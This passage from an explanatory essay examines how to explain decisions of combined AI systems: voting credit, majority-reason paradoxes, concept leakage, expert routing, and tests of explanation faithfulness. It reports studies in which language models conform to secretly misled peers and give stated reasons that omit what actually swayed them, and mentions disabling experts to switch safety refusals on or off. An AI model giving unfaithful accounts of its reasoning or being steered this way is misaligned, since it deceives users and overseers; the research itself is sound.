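Many developers use a simpler test, leaving out one component to see whether the result changes. This fails when components are redundant. Suppose a lender refuses any applicant flagged by at least one of two fraud detectors, and both flag the same applicant. The lender would still refuse the applicant if either detector were left out, so the test gives each detector a score of zero, although the refusal depends entirely on the pair. The Shapley value and the degree of responsibility are both one half for each detector.

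Shapley values handle this case better, but they depend on how one counts components. If the lender adds an exact copy of the first detector, each of the three components gets one third of the credit. The first detector and its copy together get two thirds, up from the one half that the detector had alone, although the copy adds no information and can't change any decision. The same can happen with less obvious copies, such as two models trained on nearly the same data.

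Chockler and Halpern's measure also depends on how one describes the process. In their example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. A model with only the two throws and the broken bottle gives each of them a degree of 1/2. Once the model also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's degree rises to 1 and Billy's falls to 0. Similarly, if the lender's software refuses an applicant as soon as one detector flags her, a second flag that arrives later plays no part in the refusal, and a list of the two outputs can't show this.

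One also has to decide which hypothetical changes to consider. When models A, B and C all refuse an applicant, each has a degree of responsibility of one half, because one other vote would have to change before its own became pivotal. For C, this means imagining that A and B disagree, which they never do. Chockler and Halpern mention a refined definition that rules out such unreasonable possibilities, and under it C's degree would fall to zero. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) built on the original definition to model how people intuitively judge responsibility in groups.

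When eleven components vote unanimously, a leave-one-out test gives each a score of zero, because removing any one vote leaves the decision unchanged. A lender could instead report how many votes would have had to change to reverse the decision, which in this case is six. The lender should also report which components are near-copies of one another and in what order the system used their outputs. Otherwise, people may assume the eleven votes are independent, which is a particular danger with panels of language models that make the same errors.

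### When majorities on the reasons contradict the decision

Components often give reasons as well as verdicts, and an obvious way to explain a majority decision is to report the reasons that most components accepted. Those reasons can support the opposite decision. Suppose three models each judge whether an applicant's income is sufficient and whether her debts are manageable. Each approves her only if both are true, and the majority decides:

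| | Sufficient income? | Manageable debts? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | no |
| Model 2 | no | yes | no |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A lender's three models vote two to one to refuse an applicant's loan. Two models rate her income as sufficient and two rate her debts as manageable, so a summary of the majority's reasons would read like an approval. The majority findings on income and debt are inconsistent with the majority vote, even though each model is consistent.

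The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified this problem, known as the doctrinal paradox, in courts with several judges. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) retells their example, in which a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. The judges' votes follow the same pattern as the three models' votes. The defendant is not liable if the court counts votes on liability itself, but he is liable if it counts votes on each of the two premises and then applies the law.

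With three premises, a group can unanimously reject a conclusion even though a majority accepts each premise. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each employee thinks a different one of the three necessary conditions is missing. Each condition therefore has a two-to-one majority in its favor, but all three employees vote against the sacrifice.

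List and Pettit prove that this is a general problem for procedures that resemble majority voting in certain ways. A group can decide each question by majority vote and risk contradicting itself, or it can stay consistent by sometimes overruling a majority. The lender using the three models could keep the majority's decision to refuse and instead overrule the majority on either income or debts, but the votes don't determine which.

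*The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) notes that nobody knows whether the paradox is a significant concern in practice. If the three models answered both questions at random, with yes and no equally likely, the paradox would occur in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, or about 9% of cases. Real models would agree more often than that, which should make the paradox rarer, but a lender with many applicants and several conditions might still encounter it regularly.

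*A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) quotes Kornhauser and Sager as writing that they had "no clear understanding" of how a court should proceed. *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) argues that there can be a best rule once someone specifies how group members make errors and how to measure the group's performance.

Which method performs better depends on the measure. Suppose each model judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. Counting votes on the conditions approves 80% of applicants who meet both, compared with 70% when the lender counts votes on the loan. But it also wrongly approves 9.3% of applicants who meet only one condition, compared with 6.9%. A lender that mainly wants to avoid bad loans might therefore prefer to count votes on the loan, even though that method can leave it without a coherent set of majority reasons.

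The opposite problem arises when any one defect is enough to reject something, because all the components may reject it without a majority citing the same defect. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested panels of language models that looked for faulty steps in written reasoning. The models rarely agreed on the exact step, so when a majority had to name it, the panels found only 38% to 63% of the faults, although 86% to 93% of the faults they reported were real. Collecting every fault that any model reported worked much better, but the resulting list could contain duplicates and contradictions.

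A discussion among the models produced a single, organised verdict. This verdict identified faults more accurately than the simple collection in four of the six panels and less accurately in the other two. The scoring excluded the text of the explanations, so the experiment doesn't show that discussion led to better reasons.

Designers can also make the reasons part of the combination rule. Such a rule would find the features behind each component's prediction, measure how consistent they are among components that make the same prediction, and weigh this consistency together with the number of votes. A minority with a shared reason could then outweigh a majority with different reasons. In the loan example, models 1 and 2 reject the applicant for different reasons, so their votes would carry less weight. But model 3 is alone, and a single model's reasons always count as consistent because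 there are no others to compare them with, so the rule can't rely too heavily on consistency.

*Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (2025) develops a related idea for contrastive explanations. Each model comes with a changed version of the case that would reverse its decision, and the method accepts or rejects the two together. The accepted models agree on the decision, and the accepted changed cases would reverse it, so an applicant doesn't receive advice from a rejected model. However, the final decision may go against the majority of all the models, which means the method makes the explanation fit the decision partly by changing the decision.

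A lender that wants to keep its majority vote can show the whole table of votes and state that it counts the votes on the loan itself. It can then truthfully tell the applicant that two models voted against her for different reasons, and that either model 1's assessment of her debts or model 2's assessment of her income would have had to change for her to get the loan. Adding the majority result on each condition would only confuse her, and it would be false to give "insufficient income" as the majority's reason.

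## Do components do what their labels and stated reasons say?

A lender that tells an applicant "model 2 rated your income as insufficient" assumes that model 2's income rating depends on her income. This is always true in an additive scorecard, because each table scores a single fact. But when a component learns from data, its label describes what the developers wanted it to measure, and it may have learned to measure something else, or several things at once. Language models also give written reasons, which may leave out what influenced the answer.

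### Concept scores that carry other information

A concept bottleneck model works in two stages. The first stage scores named concepts, such as "has a curved beak" for a photograph of a bird. The second stage makes the decision from those scores alone. People can read the scores and, in principle, correct a wrong one to get a better decision.

The trouble is that a score can carry information that its name doesn't mention, which researchers call leakage. Suppose that whether people repay depends only on their income, and that a lender's model has a single concept, "pays on time":

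| Applicant | Score for "pays on time" | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pays on time, adequate income | 0.9 | approve |
| Pays on time, inadequate income | 0.8 | refuse |
| Pays late, adequate income | 0.2 | approve |
| Pays late, inadequate income | 0.1 | refuse |

All four scores are correct when rounded to yes or no, so the model has perfect concept accuracy. But the second stage has learned to approve applicants with scores of 0.9 and 0.2 and to refuse those with 0.8 and 0.1. The decision depends entirely on income, which appears nowhere in the display. If a loan officer discovers that an applicant with a score of 0.2 does pay on time and corrects the score to 0.8, the lender will refuse someone it had approved.

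*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let $C_i$ be the true value of a concept, $\hat C_i$ the model's score for it, and $Y$ the outcome to be predicted. Task leakage occurs when

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If half of the applicants have an adequate income and payments are independent of income, the true concept reveals nothing about repayment, while the score reveals one full bit, enough to settle the question. A score can also leak information about other concepts.

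In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) looked for leakage in the standard test for these models, which uses 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They trained classifiers on the features that human annotators had recorded for each photograph. The best one named the right species 37.5% of the time, whereas widely used concept models exceed 70%. The 37.5% isn't a strict limit on what the named concepts can support, because a single online worker annotated each picture and yes-or-no labels leave out differences of degree that a model might detect. Still, the gap is so large that the named concepts are unlikely to account for all of the models' accuracy.

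The usual training labels make leakage easy. Developers give every photograph of a species the same labels, chosen by majority vote among the annotations for that species. A model can therefore achieve perfect concept accuracy by recognising the species and looking up its typical features, including the colour of legs that are out of view. The shared labels disagree with the annotations of individual photographs in about 18% of cases.

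Some designs also let the decision bypass the displayed scores. Concept embedding models keep a longer internal record for each concept, and Saralajew and colleagues found that the displayed scores weren't enough to reconstruct these models' predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs. One of them, ECBM, scored almost zero (0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model), but only because it predicts the label from the image without using its concepts.

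Saralajew and colleagues tested a remedy that restricts the information each concept score can use. Their most constrained design computes each score from a small patch of the photograph and keeps the features for different concepts separate. It also ignores the overall size of the feature vector and doesn't let training on species adjust the concept scores. The patches made the biggest difference. With them, a separate classifier's accuracy at identifying species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to what the human annotations support. Training the scores on the species task as well raised the classifier's accuracy again and made the concept scores less accurate.

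A score could still measure something other than the feature named in its label. With the usual species-level labels, the scores for body, wing and tail features relied on the bird's head. In concept embedding models, covering the relevant part of the bird barely changed the score.

The sub-score for past delinquency in Chen and colleagues' credit model is similarly restricted to a few related features, though it can still pick up whatever is correlated with delinquency.

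Saralajew and colleagues don't regard all leakage as a defect. They agree with Espinosa Zarlenga that some may be necessary for accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. This is a reasonable defence of the model but not of the display, which still attributes the decision to the named concepts. A developer who accepts leakage should disclose how accurate the decisions would be with yes-or-no concepts alone, and how often the displayed scores are enough to reproduce the model's decision. Readers also need to know whether removing the evidence that a score's name refers to changes that score.

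### What the choice of an expert reveals

Many large language models contain gated experts, in a design called a mixture of experts. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer has its own experts and router. For a token with internal representation $x$, the router multiplies $x$ by a learned matrix to get a score $h_i(x)$ for each expert, and turns the scores into weights:

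$$g_i(x) = \frac{\exp(h_i(x))}{\sum_j \exp(h_j(x))}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Only the few experts with the highest weights, the set $T$, process the token. The layer's output $y$ is the weighted sum of their outputs $E_i(x)$.

The open model gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers with 32 experts each, and a router in each layer picks four experts per token. A text of 500 tokens therefore involves 12,000 routing choices. Each expert outputs a list of numbers for the next layer, so developers have no verdict from an individual expert to show readers.

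It would still help if each expert had a recognisable speciality, such as medicine or mathematics. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested this in *RouterInterp* using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features with more recognisable meanings. For each expert in one layer, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and grouped them by topic. An expert with a single speciality would have all 20 in one group. Experts averaged 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in a smaller model, OLMoE-1B-7B. Random assignment would give about 16.6, so each expert's features are somewhat related, but no single concept describes an expert. For example, one expert responded both to instructions in the C programming language and to herbs and spices.

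Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for such odd combinations. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Training also rewards routers for spreading tokens evenly across experts. Since most of a text is about one subject, this sends tokens on the same subject to different experts.

One method describes each expert using many features instead of one. A language model reads examples involving 45 features and writes a description of when the router selects the expert. A second language model uses this description to predict selections in new text. These predictions had an F1 score of 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, where F1 combines the share of predicted selections that are correct with the share of actual selections found. Predictions based on lists of each expert's most frequent tokens scored 0.30, and predicting "selected" every time would score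 0.26. The method scored 0.60 on OLMoE-1B-7B.

This is clear progress, but the descriptions still predict individual choices poorly. In one version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, fewer than half of the predicted selections were correct. The descriptions also cover only when a router selects an expert, not what the expert then does to the token. A label such as "medical expert, weight 0.6" is even less informative, because medical terms may be only one of many things the expert responds to.

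A causal claim about a group of experts can be more informative than a label for each one. For example, Lasy and colleagues cite a finding that disabling a small set of experts can reliably switch a model's safety refusals on or off. This finding connects the experts to one of the combined model's behaviours without implying that they have no other role.

Displayed weights can mislead for other reasons. *SHAP-Weighted Cross-Modal Expert Fusion for Emotion and Sentiment Recognition* (Alihodzic and Skopljakovic Hubljar, 2026) combined seven classifiers that recognise emotions from text, voice, faces or some mixture of these. The weights for each case depended on the size of each classifier's feature attributions, which are numbers like Shapley values. Averaging the attributions over features made the seven weights almost equal in every case. Summing the attributions instead gave the largest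 weight in every test case to the classifier that received all three kinds of data.

The system used these weights, so displaying them would be accurate. But a reader would naturally take them as information about the case at hand, even though they hardly varied in the first version and the same classifier always dominated in the second. That classifier used text, voice and faces together, so its large weight wouldn't show which of them mattered.

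### Weighting each expert's explanation by its gate

A more ambitious approach combines explanations of the experts in the same proportions as their outputs. Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection*, built a detector with six experts that examine the possible jumps between blocks of a program's code. In the main version, the router selects two experts. An attribution method gives each jump $j$ an importance $\beta_{ij}$ for expert $i$, and the overall explanation is

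$$\beta_j = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \beta_{ij}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the weight that the router gave to expert $i$.

If the weights were the same for every program, this would be a sound way to explain the combined score, for the same reason that averaging Shapley values works for an average of scores. It would work even when the experts disagree, because if a jump raises one expert's score and lowers the other's, the attributions cancel out just as the outputs do.

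But the router computes its weights from the same program. With $F = \sum_i \alpha_i f_i$, where $f_i$ is expert $i$'s output, the effect of a small change in the input $x$ is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x} = \sum_i \alpha_i \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x} + \sum_i f_i \frac{\partial \alpha_i}{\partial x}$$

The first sum covers changes in what the experts output, and the second covers changes in how much weight they get. An explanation that only weights the experts' attributions leaves out the second sum.

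Attributions for the experts alone can miss the whole explanation of a decision. Suppose a lender has one expert that approves everybody and another that refuses everybody, and the router chooses between them according to income. Neither expert's output depends on any feature, so every attribution is zero, and so is any weighted sum of them, even though income determines every decision. Jacovi and Goldberg's film-review example had a similar gap, since the highlighted words didn't show why the selector had picked them.

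Shokouhinejad and colleagues also allow each expert's importance scores to be rescaled before they are combined. Suppose two experts have equal weights. The first gives two jumps importances of 0.8 and 0.2, and the second gives them 0.01 and 0.04. The weighted sums are 0.405 and 0.12, so the first jump scores over three times as high. If each expert's scores are first rescaled to add up to 1, both jumps get 0.5.

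The researchers tested their explanations by removing the highlighted parts of a program, or keeping only those parts, and checking whether the prediction changed. The version of the model that selected two experts and balanced their use did best on this test, and it was also the most accurate detector, at 93.6%. However, the test compared five versions of the model, not different ways of explaining the same version. It suggests that the two-expert version is the easiest to explain with weighted attributions, but doesn't show how much leaving out the router weakens the explanations.

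Applying the attribution method to the whole model, including the router, would capture gradual changes in the weights, but a gradient would still miss the point at which a small change in the program makes the router switch to another expert. The developer of a system with a few experts should therefore disclose which experts the router selected, what in the input led to that selection, and which changes would have altered it. The display should also include the usual range of each weight, so that readers can tell whether a weight of 0.6 is unusual. Such a list would be useless for the 12,000 routing choices behind a short text, where explanations that hold for the combined output seem more promising.

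### Votes, reasons and summaries in panels of language models

A panel of language models can show readers a vote count, each member's written reasons, and a summary by a final model. The vote count shows which answer won and by how much. A member's reasons at best explain only its own vote. The final model's text may only describe the others' answers, or it may explain a new decision, as in the consortium of Bandara and colleagues, where the final model writes the answer.

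Suppose three of five models reject an insurance claim, and the first model's written reasons are completely faithful. Those reasons explain only one of the three votes needed for a majority. The other two models that rejected the claim may have done so on different grounds, or because they had read the first model's answer. All three may also have learned the same false rule from similar training data. In that case the shared training explains why a majority formed, and someone would have to compare the models to find it, because a model's description of its own reasoning about the claim can't reveal it.

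Discussion between models makes the origin of a majority even harder to see. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied groups of models that answered questions over several rounds in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. About two thirds of the runs that began with a wrong majority ended with a wrong answer. When a minority was correct at the start, it failed to change the group's answer about 70% of the time. The reasons a model states in the last round may therefore support an answer it adopted from the group.

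#### How peers sway the final model

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, measured how much the other models influence the one that makes the final decision. It received answers and short justifications from five peers. The researchers had secretly told some of the peers to argue for a particular wrong answer. The table shows how often the final model was right on questions about race and ethnicity whose text contained the correct answer:

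| Peers arguing for the wrong answer | GPT-4o as final model | o4-mini as final model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 98% | 99% |
| 3 | 79% | 88% |
| 4 | 60% | 83% |
| 5 | 52% | 72% |

A misled minority had little effect on either model, but both often adopted the answer of a misled majority, even though they could read the correct answer themselves. The o4-mini model, which reasons at length before answering, followed the majority less often but still sometimes did. Both models are now old, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones. The final model's instructions were to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", so some of this conformity comes from following instructions. It still matters for explanation, because developers who want a summary give similar instructions.

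The length of an argument also mattered. When a single misled peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, the accuracy of another model, Qwen2.5 14B, fell by about 10 percentage points on questions of this type. Longer arguments also contain more points, so the result doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of length, but all the arguments supported a wrong answer.

In these experiments, the final model gave its answer without explaining it. Ko and colleagues separately asked for reasons in a few cases. In one, Qwen2.5 14B openly cited "the majority of the responses". In another, it adopted the view of a single wrong peer and repeated that peer's claim that there wasn't enough information. That peer had written five sentences, while the others wrote one each. Ko and colleagues think the length of the peer's response influenced the model, though one case can't establish that. The model's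 stated reason was about the evidence, so a reader wouldn't suspect that length had any influence.

A few selected cases also can't show how often written reasons omit an influence. To measure that, researchers have to change one influence at a time, as Ko and colleagues did with the number of misled peers, and check how often the reasons mention it when it changes the answer.

#### Agreement without independent evidence

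When five models give the same answer for similar reasons, whether they count as five pieces of evidence depends on how their errors are related. Suppose each model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five are right in 32.8% of cases and all five are wrong in 0.03%, so a unanimous answer is wrong about one time in a thousand.

Now suppose that all five models share a misconception that makes them wrong on one question in ten. On the rest, their errors are independent and each model is right 89% of the time, so its overall accuracy is still 80%. All five are now right in about 50% of cases and wrong in 10%, so a unanimous answer is wrong one time in six. A reader can't detect this change from the vote count or the five sets of reasons.

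In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call such agreement "confabulation consensus". They attribute it to similar training data, shared biases from later training, and prompts that steer all the models the same way. Their system arranges the members' reasoning steps in a tree, finds the points where the reasoning diverges, and has another model compare the evidence for each branch. When the majority was wrong but some member was right, cases that majority voting gets wrong by definition, the system found the correct answer 65% of the time on one set of maths problems and 82% on another.

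These recoveries show that the correct reasoning was available, but not why most members missed it, so they don't directly measure shared errors. The system can't help when every member makes the same mistake, because the tree then has no correct branch. The model that compares the branches may itself favour the more popular one, although Yang and colleagues trained it on examples meant to discourage this.

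Pitre and colleagues found further signs that adding models doesn't necessarily add evidence. Increasing a group from three models to seven didn't significantly reduce failures. Giving the models access to retrieved documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require combining several facts. Groups of copies of the same model also had more trouble recovering from errors than mixed groups. The researchers suggest this may be because the copies share blind spots.

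#### What stated reasons are still good for

Stated reasons may be useful even if they are incomplete. If a model says that it followed the majority, a reader can predict that it would have answered differently had the majority been different. Qwen2.5 14B, the model that gave this reason, behaved roughly that way. On gender questions of the same type, its accuracy fell from 65% with two misled peers to 40% with three, when the misled peers became the majority. But its accuracy had already fallen from 81% to 65% when the second misled peer joined, which a reader wouldn't expect from the stated reason.

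This defence makes sense as long as people treat the reasons as a hypothesis about the model's behaviour. They can test that hypothesis by checking whether readers predict the model's answers better with the reasons than without them. Better predictions wouldn't show that the reasons record how the model reached its answer, and a reason that predicts one member's vote may explain little about the panel's decision.

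A panel's developer should therefore disclose the voting rule, the answers that members gave before seeing each other's, and any changes they made afterwards. If a final model writes the answer, readers also need its instructions, the answer it gives without seeing the members' answers, and some evidence of how easily those answers can change its own. Drawing on Yang and colleagues' tree, the developer could also show the first step where the members disagreed and which members took each side. For unanimous answers, the most important information is which members share a base model or read the same documents, and how often they have made the same mistakes on questions with known answers.

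## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the decision. A test of faithfulness is useful only if a false explanation could fail it. Asking readers whether an explanation makes sense does not test faithfulness, because a plausible but false explanation would pass.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give an example of a test that meets this standard. Researchers asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their explanation was that an internal feature for Texas becomes active on the way to the answer, Austin. They then replaced that feature with one for California, and the model answered Sacramento. If it had still answered Austin, they would have had to give up the explanation.

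Natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's internal activity into English, have a weaker criterion. One language model describes the activity, a second tries to recreate it from the description, and training rewards them when the recreation is close. A close recreation shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activity. If the first model wrote "late payments" whenever a lender's model had registered a low income, and the second had learned the same code, the second could recreate the activity perfectly from a false description. The developers make such a code less likely by training the first model to stay close to ordinary English summaries, and they backed up their main findings with other methods.

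Researchers have four main ways to test whether an explanation is faithful. They scramble the model, remove the factors the explanation lists, plant a known cause, or use the explanation to predict new decisions.

### Scrambling the model

Saliency maps are meant to show which parts of a picture mattered most to a neural network's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several methods of drawing these maps. To erase what a network had learned, they replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and drew a new map after each step. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it had to memorise answers unrelated to the pictures, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. If a map stays the same throughout, it can't depend on what the network learned.

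The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Maps of simple gradients, which measure how the score responds to a small change in each pixel, did change, and so did GradCAM maps. Other methods were harder to judge by eye. With integrated gradients, a bird was still visible in the map after the researchers had scrambled several layers, although the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it. Some maps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

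The combination rule is part of a combined model, so a tester can change the rule and see whether the explanation changes. Suppose five models vote three to two to approve a loan. The lender approves the loan under majority rule but refuses it if the vote must be unanimous. The list of votes is the same in both cases, so without the rule it fails as an explanation of the decision. The same list would pass if the tester scrambled the models instead, because the votes would change. The tester therefore has to change the part that the explanation is supposed to cover.

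Explanations of gated models can fail in the same way. In the earlier example, a router uses income to choose between an expert that approves everybody and one that refuses everybody, and the weighted attributions are zero for every feature. Scrambling the router would change many decisions, but the attributions would all still be zero.

A developer could test a panel of language models by swapping the members' answers between cases and checking whether the final model's summary changes. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) applies similar logic to AI agents that analyse data, by comparing an agent's "yes" with its answers on pure noise. The agent's conclusions passed both of the paper's checks on five of 11 datasets and failed both on another five. On the remaining dataset, the agent clearly answered yes, but its answers were too similar to those it gave on noise.

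The results of such tests depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the scrambling test on images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation now passed. One likely reason for the difference is that a map of a single-object picture has little to highlight besides that object, whether or not the network is trained. Failing the test on one set of pictures therefore does not prove that a method's maps are unaffected by the model on all pictures.

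Passing the test proves even less, because a map can depend on the model and still highlight the wrong regions. A serial number computed from the model's weights would pass, since it would change whenever anyone scrambled them, but it wouldn't explain anything. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its maps changed a lot after scrambling and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test can't support that conclusion, because it only rules out maps that don't depend on the model.

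### Removing what the explanation lists

Removal tests check more directly whether the listed features matter. The tester deletes them and measures how far the model's score for its decision falls. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set out two common versions. Let $s(x)$ be the score for the decision, $R$ the listed features, $x^{\setminus R}$ the case without them, and $x^{R}$ the case with only them:

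$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

A high comprehensiveness score means the decision depends on the listed features. Despite the name, a low sufficiency score is better, because it means those features alone support the decision almost as well as the whole case does.

Random explanations sometimes do well on such tests, though they should do badly. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, measured how an image classifier's accuracy fell as they masked pixels in the order of importance given by GradCAM maps. Accuracy fell faster when they masked pixels in a random order, which makes a random map the better explanation by this measure.

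A likely reason is that pictures with scattered holes are unlike anything in the training data, so the network fails because the input is unfamiliar, regardless of which pixels are missing. The same can happen with a loan application. If a tester deletes the applicant's income by setting it to zero, the score may fall because the model has rarely seen an employed applicant with no income.

The result can also depend on what the tester puts in place of the missing part. Suppose models A, B and C all vote to refuse an applicant a loan, and the explanation is that A and B voted against her. If the tester drops those two votes, C alone still refuses her, and A and B seem not to matter. If the tester replaces the two votes with approvals, she gets the loan by two votes to one.

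One remedy for strange inputs is to retrain. In ROAR, a method Wang and Wang describe, the tester trains a new model each time the number of masked pixels changes, so that masked pictures are no longer unfamiliar. But the new model may reach the same answer another way. Suppose the lender's decisions on its 1,000 applicants depend on income alone, and income and payment record nearly always go together. If the tester removes income and trains a new model on the same decisions, that model can use payment record instead and still match 960 of the decisions. Income would then appear to matter very little. Retraining measures how much the remaining features reveal about the decision, which may have little to do with what the original model used.

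The measured effect of a component also depends on whether the lender deletes it from the rule or refits the rule without it. The learned rule $F = 1.5A - 0.5B$ gives an applicant with $A = 0.6$ and $B = 0.9$ a score of 0.45, just short of approval. Deleting the term for B raises her score to 0.90. If the lender instead refits the rule with A alone, A gets a weight of 1 and her score is 0.60. So B lowered her score by 0.45 under deletion and by 0.15 under refitting.

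The larger number is based on the rule the lender actually used, but deleting the term is the same as setting B's output to zero, which would be a prediction that she is certain to default. The smaller number comes from comparing her score with a different model's. Varying B's output within its normal range for people like her, while keeping the rule fixed, would be more informative for an applicant.

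### Planting a known cause

Removal tests are easier to interpret when researchers know in advance which features matter. They can arrange this by training a model to rely on a shortcut they choose. They then change only the shortcut to confirm that the decision changes, and check whether the explanation includes the shortcut.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks* ran this kind of test on images that each contained a shape and a digit. One network learned to name the shape and another learned to name the digit. The saliency maps highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. This is better evidence than the scrambling test provides, because a map that changed but highlighted the wrong object would have failed.

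When the cause of a model's decision is known, researchers can also use it to detect a bad measure of explanations. Wang and Wang used a simple linear model that recognises handwritten digits, so that they could read each pixel's contribution directly from its weight. They changed the weights for the top left pixel until it contributed more than any other pixel to every digit's score. The model's accuracy stayed at 79.51%. However, the score on the Pointing Game, a popular measure that checks whether the most important pixel lies on the object, fell from 100% to 0%, although the explanation was exactly right about the model's scores.

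The corner pixel raised the scores of all ten digits by the same amount, so it didn't affect which digit the model chose. An explanation of why the model chose 7 rather than 1 therefore doesn't need to mention it. Researchers who plant a cause should make sure that it affects the decision and not just the score.

With language models, researchers usually plant the cue in the prompt. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes an experiment in which the correct option always came first in the example questions. Models then tended to choose the first option even when it was wrong, and adapted their explanations to fit.

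Agarwal and colleagues also give an example in which only the order of the options changes. A model had to judge whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. When "plausible" was option B, it chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When "implausible" was option B, it chose B again and explained that midfielders like Silva don't usually take throws. The order of the options evidently affected the answer, but neither explanation mentions it.

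In other tests, researchers cut off the reasoning that a model writes before its answer halfway through, or insert a mistake into it. If the answer stays the same, they conclude that the model probably didn't need the written reasoning to reach it. The stated reason may still be true, because a model could solve an easy problem without written steps and correctly describe what its answer depends on.

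Planted cues in prompts have become less useful as models have improved. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this the vanishing signal problem. If a model ignores the cue, a faithful explanation need not mention it, so the test gives no result. Even an explanation that reveals a crude planted shortcut may miss a subtle one the model learned from its ordinary training data.

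Planting a shortcut in one component of a combined model would be a good way to test whether a display reports reasons for the combined decision or only for the components' votes. Suppose researchers train model B to approve every application that arrives on a Sunday, while models A and C decide on other grounds and the majority wins. An explanation of B's vote should mention the day for every Sunday application. An explanation of the combined decision should mention it only when A and C disagree, because B's vote doesn't change the outcome when they agree.

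### Predicting decisions on changed cases

If an explanation correctly reports what a decision depends on, it should help people predict what the model would decide in similar cases. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". This is a poor policy, but if an explanation states it, people can predict which harmless requests the model will refuse.

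In this test, a person or another model first sees a case, the decision and a changed version of the case, and predicts the decision on the changed version. They then predict it again with the explanation. Without the first prediction, an explanation would get credit for decisions that were easy to guess anyway. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this procedure for questions about a text, where the changed version asks a different question about the same passage.

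Mayne and colleagues measure the gain as the rise in accuracy divided by the room left for improvement:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is $0.09/0.30 = 0.30$, so the explanation removes 30% of the errors. A gain of 1 means every prediction is now correct, and a negative gain means the explanation made the predictions less accurate.

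The researchers tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly yes-or-no judgments such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. In each pair, the changed case was another case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five language models, some also among the 18, made the predictions. Every tested model's explanations of its own answers improved these predictions, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%.

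This could happen even if the explanations contained nothing specific to the model. Any sensible account of why a patient might have heart disease could help someone guess how a sensible model would judge the next patient. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They did this for the three strongest models in each family:

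| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations did better than other models' explanations in every family, but by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues see this advantage as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Explanations from other models provided about nine tenths of the gain, so most of the gain seems to come from knowledge of the subject or from criteria that the models share. The difference between the columns is a better measure of what a model reports about itself than the gain alone.

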